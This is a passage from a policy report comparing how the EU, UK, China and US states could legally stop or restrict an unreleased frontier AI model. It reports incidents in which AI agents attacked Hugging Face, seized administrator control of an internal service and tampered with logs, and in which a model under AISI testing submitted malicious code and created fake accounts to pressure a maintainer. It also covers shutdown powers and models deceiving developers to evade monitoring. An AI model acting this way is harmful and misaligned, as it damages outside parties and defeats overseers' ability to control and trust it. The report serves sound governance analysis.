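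The OpenAI case could settle part of this, because the company never intended to release the prototype that caused most of the damage. According to Constantin, lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covered either company's tests. But the people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An attack on outside companies also gives the Commission a much stronger case than a warning about something that has so far happened only inside one company.

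### The test case in days

Suppose the developer sells other models in Europe and also gives its warning to the AI Office. If officials used the ordinary procedure and nothing went badly wrong, the process might run as follows, with estimated times.

| Step | Shortest time the rules allow | Plausible time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information and study the answer | Not fixed | 10 days | Day 10 |
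| Consult the AI Board | Not fixed | 5 days | Day 15 |
| Obtain access and test the model | Not fixed | 30 days | Day 45 |
| Hear the developer | 10 working days | 14 days | Day 59 |
| Request measures | Not fixed | 5 days | Day 64 |
| After a refusal, send preliminary findings and receive a reply | 21 days for the reply | 35 days | Day 99 |
| Impose a fine | Not fixed | 14 days | Day 113 |

This is probably optimistic. On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the Commission was still on the first row, although it had lacked enforcement powers for the first 12 of those days. The Board could also cause delays. It met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, so officials would have to consult it in writing or call a special meeting.

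An interim order would be faster. Officials could request information on Tuesday with a Thursday deadline, skip the hearing because of the urgency, and adopt a decision on Friday. They would then have to hear the developer and promptly review the order. The rules don't rule out this timetable, but the Commission would need to find a prima facie breach, and a developer that had just volunteered a warning might not have committed one. It might have failed to notify the Commission of the model or to assess the risks of developing it, but if it had met both obligations, officials would have no infringement to act on, despite the warning.

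They would also have to decide what to prohibit. The rules mention only keeping a model off the market, but the word "including" leaves room for other measures, so the Commission could try to forbid internal use. Such an order would rest on both a disputed interim power and a disputed reading of the research exemption, so the Commission's lawyers would be unlikely to approve it within the week. A phone call asking the company to pause, under threat of an order, is more likely to get a result in that time.

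### An order confined to the EU market

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU. A developer in San Francisco could therefore obey an order to restrict or withdraw a model by cutting off its European customers, while still training the model, using it for research and selling it elsewhere. It would be unlikely to shut down worldwide, as Anthropic did in June, because it could identify European customers fairly well from their billing details and internet addresses.

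Requests to reduce a systemic risk could reach further than a sales ban. If the Commission asked a developer to protect the weights better or to limit what a model could do without supervision, the company would have to change how it worked in the United States, because it has no separate research department for Europe. Such a request would be more useful in the test case than a ban but, unlike a ban, it requires the Commission to complete an evaluation first.

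The Commission has leverage over an American company because the company wants to keep selling in Europe. Fines depend on worldwide turnover, and Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. As with a threat of US export controls, a developer that valued its internal model more than its European sales could give up those sales. The Commission could still pursue the developer for earlier breaches, but it would lose most of its power over the developer's future work, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the EU market.

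The threat of US retaliation could also make the Commission hesitate. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. An order against a leading American developer's most important research project would be a much larger provocation, unless US officials also wanted the model restricted.

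## The UK AI Security Institute and the proposed power to shut down data centres

The United Kingdom has no law written for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has skilled testers who examine models with their developers' consent, but it cannot give orders. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, but the House of Commons passed the relevant bill without voting on his proposal. Ministers already have very broad emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, although they would struggle to use them in the test case.

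### Staff and access without legal powers

The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The minister for AI told Parliament in October that it has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The European AI Office reported only slightly more staff in total in 2025.

Narayan did not say how much money or computing power AISI has. If AISI has about eight times CAISI's funding, as the Associated Press reported, it receives roughly $80 million a year. When the government founded the institute, it promised it priority access to a network of public supercomputers. The Treasury can advance money to departments from its Contingencies Fund for a sudden large expense, before Parliament has voted for the spending. A British minister may therefore be able to rent computing power at short notice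 more easily than CAISI could.

AISI measures what models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks, and tests their safeguards. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it deliberately does this with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In October it was testing several new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

AISI has good contacts with developers. In May, Narayan told MPs that it had dealt with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and with Anthropic over Mythos, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). At the time, European officials were still waiting for access to Mythos.

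But AISI could lose this access. In October Narayan said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They would not have needed to negotiate if AISI had a legal right to test the models. The US government's part in the talks suggests that it can influence what British testers see.

If a developer refused, AISI could test whatever the company sold to the public and advise ministers about the rest. Members of both Houses have tried to strengthen its position. One Commons amendment would have required the national team that handles cyber incidents to send AISI technical information within 72 hours when an incident materially involved machine learning. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed giving AISI "standards, inspection and enforcement powers", according to UK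 Parliament's list of amendments (2026).

A government laboratory can also cause the kind of emergency it is supposed to help prevent, as an incident at AISI showed. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems and found that agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI later reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

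### The frontier AI bill that did not arrive

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers did not introduce a bill that year and postponed it during 2025.

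By July 2026 the emphasis had changed. A minister asked in the Lords about AI legislation pointed to AISI and to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan has described the government's approach as building expertise in AISI, developing private firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use". Under this approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and a financial regulator deals with AI in banks. A model used only for its developer's own research may have no such regulator.

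The incidents that summer put pressure on this position. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a legal requirement. A month later, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). They have since added new AI powers to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.

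### Sobel's shutdown power

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for operators of essential services, such as energy, water and health care, and extends them to large data centres. Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have added a power to shut down data centres. Sobel worked on it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

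The Secretary of State, a senior minister, would decide whether an emergency existed. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- someone or something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre had caused or contributed to this;
- the result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

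The minister could then order the shutdown of a whole data centre or only the AI system. Data centres also hold patient records and run financial systems, so closing an entire site to stop one model could disrupt essential services. Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate.

Sobel's proposal is unusually detailed about practical preparation. Operators of data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders, and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they could reopen. Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence. If officials reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or might be about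 to, they could close its premises and turn off its systems themselves.

The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the measures, or order compensation. Sobel attached this right only to the enforcement measures, not to the original shutdown order. To challenge the order itself, an operator would probably have to seek judicial review, the usual route for contesting a minister's decision.

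The drafting has two larger weaknesses for a government that wants to act within days. First, the clause says only that regulations "may confer" the shutdown power, so ministers would still have had to write those regulations and put them before Parliament.

Second, an AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if the company makes it available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. This excludes a model that only its developer uses. For example, if OpenAI had run its July tests in a British data centre, the research prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face would have fallen outside the definition. The minister could not have closed the data centre instead, because the same definition of an emergency applies to both kinds of order.

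ControlAI says the amendment could have been the first law to define superintelligence. The word appears only in a list of subjects that the government would have had to cover in six-monthly reports on possible causes of an emergency. A minister could not have used the shutdown power merely because a company was building a superintelligent system.

### What happened in Parliament

The Commons debated Sobel's amendment with many others on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs voted on only three amendments, as Valerie Vaz MP (2026) records, and Sobel's was not among them. The government won all three votes. The bill then passed without a final vote and went to the Lords.

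In a closing defence of the bill, the minister praised its "deliberate, technology-agnostic approach" and said it gave the government proportionate powers to respond to imminent threats to national security (Hansard, 2026). Both arguments count against a special power for AI, although the minister made them about the bill as a whole. A general power can deal with threats that nobody foresaw, but it does not require anyone to install shutdown equipment or practise using it.

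The debate took place four days after the US order against Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited that order as evidence that a foreign decision could derail Britain's digital plans.

In September, Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar shutdown powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. By then, the US Congress had received its own proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act.

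### The government's alternatives

Baroness Lloyd, the minister handling the bill in the Lords, proposed a power to give "vendor-related directions". The Secretary of State could order an organization that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's product, or to disable or modify it, if its use could create a risk to national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. The power would cover British suppliers and those providing products from abroad, so a minister could, for instance, tell an electricity company to disconnect an American AI model.

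This procedure could be quick. The minister could skip consultation and keep the order secret where national security required it. Parliament would normally have to approve the regulations that list who can receive such orders, but in an urgent case the minister could make them immediately. They would then lapse unless both Houses approved them within 28 days, not counting most long breaks in Parliament's sittings.

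Another part of the bill lets the minister give directions to a regulated company because of a national security risk connected with its own systems. Operators of the largest data centres will be regulated companies. Unlike Sobel's proposal, this power does not depend on how many people use a model, so it might cover a data centre in Britain where a developer was running an unreleased model. The minister would still have to link the risk to the data centre's network, which would be difficult if the concern was about the developer's research and the network was working normally.

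On 19 October the government added a clause aimed more directly at AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says its purpose is to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from happening again. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly. If a British energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier", wherever it was based. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests, and penalize it for refusing.

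Smith thinks the clause would legally require some of the access AISI now gets voluntarily, but would not necessarily let anyone stop a model. Smith objects that the government introduced it at the last stage for major changes, leaving probably only one day, 26 October, for proper scrutiny. The clause also depends on further regulations and a consultation with industry, so passing the bill would not by itself give officials a power they could use that week.

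### The Civil Contingencies Act

Two weeks before the June debate, Sobel named AI and data centres as one of two kinds of national emergency that called for long-term planning, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets the British government respond to national emergencies with temporary regulations. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including banning specified activities and allowing officials to seize or destroy property.

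The Act defines an emergency as a situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. Threats to human welfare include deaths, injuries, and disruption to money, energy, communications or health services. The situation may arise abroad.

The government can make regulations only if it is satisfied that:

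- the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some part of it;
- the need is urgent, because existing law would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough.

The regulations must also be proportionate and compatible with human rights. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can do so alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they expire after 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones if the conditions are still met. Anyone who breaks them faces up to three months in prison or a fine.

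If an AI system were attacking British hospitals from a data centre in London, a minister could probably use the 2004 Act to order the operator to switch it off the same day. Sobel's shutdown power would therefore have added little legal authority in the disaster it was meant for. Its main benefit would have been preparation, because under the 2004 Act a minister might send the order to an operator that had never practised a shutdown and could not securely check that the order was genuine.

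The Act is much less suitable for a warning about something that has not yet happened. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament. Faster AI research does not by itself threaten anyone's life or electricity supply. Ministers would have to show how it could soon lead to such harm, and a court could strike down the regulations if it found ministers had not met the conditions.

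Other existing laws are narrower. For instance, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind acquisitions in AI and other sensitive industries, but a company doesn't acquire anything by using its own model.

### The test case in Britain

Suppose an American developer also gives its Monday warning to AISI. The institute's staff would know whom to call and could probably begin testing within days if the company cooperated. Like CAISI's testers, they could look for dangerous skills and weak safeguards, but would need the company's records to judge how much the model was accelerating research.

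By Wednesday, ministers could ask the developer to pause. If it refused, their options would be poor.

| Power | Status | What ministers would have to show | Effect on a model used only by its developer in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act regulations | In force | A serious emergency is happening or about to happen | Could restrict staff and computers in Britain |
| Sobel's shutdown power | The Commons did not vote on it | A widely available model has helped compromise an important network | None |
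| Directions about suppliers | Proposed by the government in 2026 | Using the product could endanger national security | None, though British customers might have to stop using the developer's other models |
| October clause on AI | Proposed by the government in 2026 | The developer supplies an essential service, under regulations still to come | Perhaps inspection and testing |

The main obstacle is that the leading developers train and run their models largely outside the UK, where British officials can't inspect a data centre or enforce an order to turn it off. A ban on internal use could stop a developer's London employees from working with a model while their colleagues in California continued. A company ordered to stop running the model in a British data centre could run another copy elsewhere. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters and many of its researchers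 are in London, but its parent company is American and owns data centres around the world.

Ministers could threaten to restrict the developer's public products, as the United States and the EU could, but Britain's threat would be weaker. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding and repairing software flaws. Removing a leading model from hospitals and power companies might harm them more than the developer. Companies already delay or withhold 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, according to Centre for the Governance of AI research that Smith cites. They might delay more if Britain became a riskier market.

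The quickest useful step would probably be for AISI to share its findings with CAISI and for British ministers to ask the US government to act. The limits of US export-control powers would then constrain what American officials could do.

Even deciding whom to call might take time. In October, Narayan said the government was only "taking the first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. AISI was working on the plan with the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital policy, while a separate AI taskforce under Lord Vallance reported to the Prime Minister.

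## China's emergency response system and its extension to AI

China, like Britain, has no law written for frontier models but has a general emergency law that officials might use instead. A regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), reviews AI services before the public can use them. The national planning agency promised in November to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

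### Four phases and four grades

The Emergency Response Law dates from 2007. The current text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or could cause serious harm to society and that requires emergency measures. The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public security, and divides the government's work into four phases.

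| Phase | What officials can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Register and inspect hazards, and order their owners to take precautions | At any time |
| Monitoring and early warning | Issue a blue, yellow, orange or red alert; under the two highest, guard important sites and close threatened places | When an emergency is about to happen or has become more likely |
| Response and rescue | Forbid the use of equipment, close sites and halt business activities that could make the harm worse | After the emergency has occurred |
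| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate the causes, assess the damage and repair it | Once the danger is under control |

Officials also grade most emergencies as ordinary, relatively large, major or especially major, based on their harm and extent. County and city leaders normally handle the two lower grades, and provincial leaders handle the two higher ones. National leaders step in if necessary.

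The law also requires governments to budget for emergencies and lets them draw on reserve funds after a disaster or accident. They can requisition equipment and buildings urgently needed in an emergency, if they pay compensation. A Chinese official who needed computing power to test a dangerous model might therefore be able to take over part of a data centre, whereas CAISI would have to rent the computing power or ask the developer for help.

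### How AI entered the emergency plans

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new national emergency plan (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). The plan requires officials to monitor AI safety, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual movements in financial markets. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI.

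The plan's list of emergencies doesn't mention AI. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and it includes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, so officials would probably treat an AI emergency as one of these at first. The CAC, under its Communist Party name, would then coordinate the response.

Another official document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, describes a risk close to the test case. The 2024 version, written under the CAC's guidance, warned that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence might come first, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. However, the framework is guidance and gives nobody the power to respond to such a leap.

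The most detailed instructions come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its September 2025 guidelines apply the four phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into ten categories, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks (MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025)). The guidelines, which are also not binding, recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

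China's leaders went further in the five-year plan of March 2026, which calls for a system to manage risk across AI's whole life cycle, including emergency response, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Legislators have moved more slowly. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》等十五部法律的决定* (2026) amended the Emergency Response Law in November, but changed only which levels of government must write emergency-system plans.

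### Filling the gaps with frontier safety policies

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* first appeared in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. For each of the four phases, it discusses what companies and officials could do about an AI catastrophe, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

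China already requires providers of public AI services to assess their models before release. Under a national standard, they should also monitor the models afterwards and plan for security emergencies. Companies must also report cybersecurity incidents. But these measures mostly address objectionable content and ordinary security problems. No rule requires regular tests for capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, or specifies in advance what a company must do if it finds them.

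The paper proposes filling this gap with frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to testing for dangerous capabilities and taking set precautions when a model reaches a threshold. Before the CAC registered a model, the developer would have to adopt such a policy and test for catastrophic risks, perhaps with tests the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built. The policy would have to include several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so that the developer had a plan ready before the model reached them.

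In a draft safety standard from February 2024, TC260 told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks in the final standard instead concern matters such as content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability.

Voluntary promises have produced little public evidence. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models before release, but the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of 13 developers had published results of risk evaluations. None of the three Chinese companies that promised safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit had published one, though neither had five of the 17 other signatories. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills without releasing the results.

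Frontier safety policies would mainly help with prevention and early warning. For the response phase, the paper recommends suspending public and internal access to critically dangerous models, and having computing providers cut off any model that is spreading on its own. It presents these as possible measures and does not identify a Chinese law that would authorize an order to stop internal use.

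The proposal also has a weakness in the test case. Developers register a model before offering it to the public, so a developer that kept its best model to itself would never register it. The developer might already have a safety policy from registering an earlier model, but regulators would have to write the requirement so that the policy also covered unreleased models.

### What regulators can already order

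Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI have required providers to register any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and to pass a security assessment. The model must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and be reasonably reliable. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), the standard for these assessments was mostly about preventing content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

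Chinese regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The Cyberspace Administration of China can order products withdrawn without going to court (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). That power works best against hosted services, but many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which no regulator can recall.

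The government can also restrict what its own organizations use. Early in 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Officials acted on a risk from an AI system's autonomous behaviour, but they restricted its users rather than its developers.

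Two months later, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling agent developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. In October 2025 legislators had also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, describes it as a statement of principle that creates no direct legal duties for most companies.

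China's reporting deadlines for cybersecurity incidents are much shorter than the EU's. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and other network operators have four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In China, operators must report incidents rated "relatively large" or above, such as those affecting the personal information of more than a million people (Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025)).

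These deadlines apply only after harm has occurred. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident must damage networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them. A company whose unreleased model had become dangerously capable would therefore have nothing to report. The criteria for the most serious incidents also reflect the government's concern with content. According to Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an incident can qualify if it affects an important government system or news site and spreads illegal information that is reposted 100,000 times.

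| Power | What has to happen first | Could it stop a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company wants to offer a service to the public | No |
| Suspension of a service | The provider breaks the rules | No, though officials could threaten its public products |
| Incident reporting | Networks, systems or data suffer harm above a threshold | No, and officials would only receive information |
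| Order to take precautions under the Emergency Response Law | Officials identify a hazard that could cause a disaster or accident | Perhaps, if they can treat a model as a hazard |
| Order to halt activities under the same law | A disaster, accident or public health incident has occurred | Yes, but too late in the test case |

### Who could examine the model

China has several technical bodies that could help. CNCERT handles computer emergencies, and the state research institute CAICT tests AI systems. In 2025 CAICT examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and classed two as high risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and its methods resemble those in the United States and Britain.

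These bodies also know people at the companies. CNCERT, a national security-testing centre and a technical centre of the CAC worked with Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group on TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely. Working together on a standard helps officials know whom to call, but it does not give them access to unreleased models.

There is little public evidence about the government's technical capacity. None of these bodies appears to publish how many of its staff can test a frontier model, how much computing power it has, or whether developers show it models before release. There is no published Chinese counterpart to METR's work inside Anthropic. Reuters found that China had not proposed permanent independent monitors at AI companies, although its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors.

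Chinese officials and state researchers have described weaknesses in how the country manages AI risks. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) acknowledges that AI safety testing is getting harder and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly. In September the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen also wanted faster work on laws covering both AI research and AI use, which suggests that he thought existing law was inadequate.

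### The test case in China

Suppose the developer is Chinese and tells the CAC on Monday that an unreleased model is sharply speeding up the company's research. The Emergency Response Law requires anyone who notices abnormal signs of a possible emergency to report them immediately. A company could argue that faster research is not such a sign, but this one has chosen to report it.

CAC officials could be in the company's offices by Wednesday. They moved almost that quickly in September, after Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of secretly sending customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. The CAC summoned all seven within 12 days of press coverage of Anthropic's report, according to reporting by The Information that Stan summarizes. It also sent staff to DeepSeek and Moonshot to question executives and employees (Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026)). But officials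 were worried that sensitive military, police and business data had reached an American company, and data security law gave them a clear reason to investigate. A warning about a model's capability would not give them such a reason.

Officials could try to restrict the model by treating it as a hazard and ordering precautions, such as limiting who can use it. Legislators wrote the hazard provision for dangers that governments can register and inspect, and it is uncertain whether it covers a model. If a government believed that the model made a serious accident more likely, it could instead issue an orange or red alert. The alert would let it post guards at the company, which would help protect the weights. The national plan also mentions suspending work and production during an alert, but only "in accordance with law". The Emergency Response Law refers to closing places and restricting activities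 in public places, so officials would need another legal basis for halting a research project.

In practice, the company would probably stop by Friday if senior officials told it to, because it needs the CAC's approval for future products and officials can withdraw its existing ones. Checking that it had stopped would be harder, since no inspectors follow its work from day to day. These powers would be almost useless against an American developer, whose staff and computers would be outside China.

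### Does China need a specific legal power?

The Chinese government is much better placed than the British government to make companies comply without a law written for the purpose. It regulates the industry, invests in it and buys from it, and it can withdraw a product without a court's permission. A company that refused a direct instruction on national security would be taking an enormous risk. The lack of a clause on internal use therefore probably matters less in China than in the EU.

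The September investigation shows why authority is not enough. Public accounts trace the investigation to Anthropic's report, even though the CAC regulates the companies Anthropic named and Anthropic said it had found misuse going back to December 2025. The CAC may have known more than it disclosed. If it did not, Chinese officials, like the American officials who learned about Fable's jailbreak from Amazon, could act quickly once told of the problem but had not found it themselves.

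A specific law could also help officials learn of dangers sooner by requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities before they caused harm and giving inspectors a continuing right to see training records. It could also establish who decides how to respond. The emergency law makes county governments responsible for emergencies in their areas, while the national plan puts provincial leaders in charge of the most serious ones and has the CAC coordinate cybersecurity incidents. Without such rules, an official who received a warning might pass it to superiors and wait for instructions.

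Broad discretion may even make warnings less likely, since a Chinese developer, like an American one, might keep quiet to protect its most valuable project. The government's interests could add to the problem, because it wants Chinese companies to catch up with American ones, and officials who asked a leading developer to pause would be slowing a project that other parts of the state were paying for.

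## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal AI statute, but three states have passed laws for frontier models. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely on disclosure and fines. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to creating a power to stop a model. Legislators passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

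### SB 1047 and the full shutdown

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to build the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model, and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down their customers' models, so a company other than the developer could often have shut a model down.

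No official could have used either switch directly. Each developer's safety plan would have set out the conditions under which it would shut a model down. If a developer broke the law, the state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million.

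The bill also covered internal use. It banned using a model for anything beyond training or evaluating that model if this posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The ban would arguably have covered using the model to design its successor. The attorney general could therefore have sued over a predicted harm, but would have struggled to prove an "unreasonable risk" to a judge within days.

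SB 1047, which did not become law, would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. A critical failure of technical controls would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Between 4 and 7 July 2026, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If the bill had been law and this had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face ended.

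### The arguments over the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he raised no specific objection to the shutdown duty.

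Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told legislators the bill would endanger the open-source models that startups rely on and that it depended on standards that did not exist, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. However, developers also had to take reasonable care that modified versions caused no critical harm, which is difficult once anyone can download and alter a model.

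Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, published Calvin's statement.

Newsom was right that a compute threshold can miss important models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, all from xAI and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) by the Washington think tank CSIS. The list did not include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Yet a year after the veto, Newsom signed a law with the same threshold. The new law dropped the shutdown duty, which CSIS describes as one of the vetoed bill's most controversial provisions. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or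 Michigan.

### What the three laws require

A developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about each release and report critical safety incidents. Most of the other duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that SB 53, California's law, sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

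The details below come mainly from the texts of California's SB 53, as passed by the Legislature; New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Assembly, 2026); and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). California's starting date is from the Longterm Wiki, and the Illinois penalties are from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

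| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
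| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

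The short deadlines in New York and Illinois help only if a reportable incident has occurred. All three laws define a critical safety incident the same way. In most cases, someone must already have been harmed, for instance because a developer lost control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and this materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 may have depended on whether the agents' tampering with logs counted as this kind of deception.

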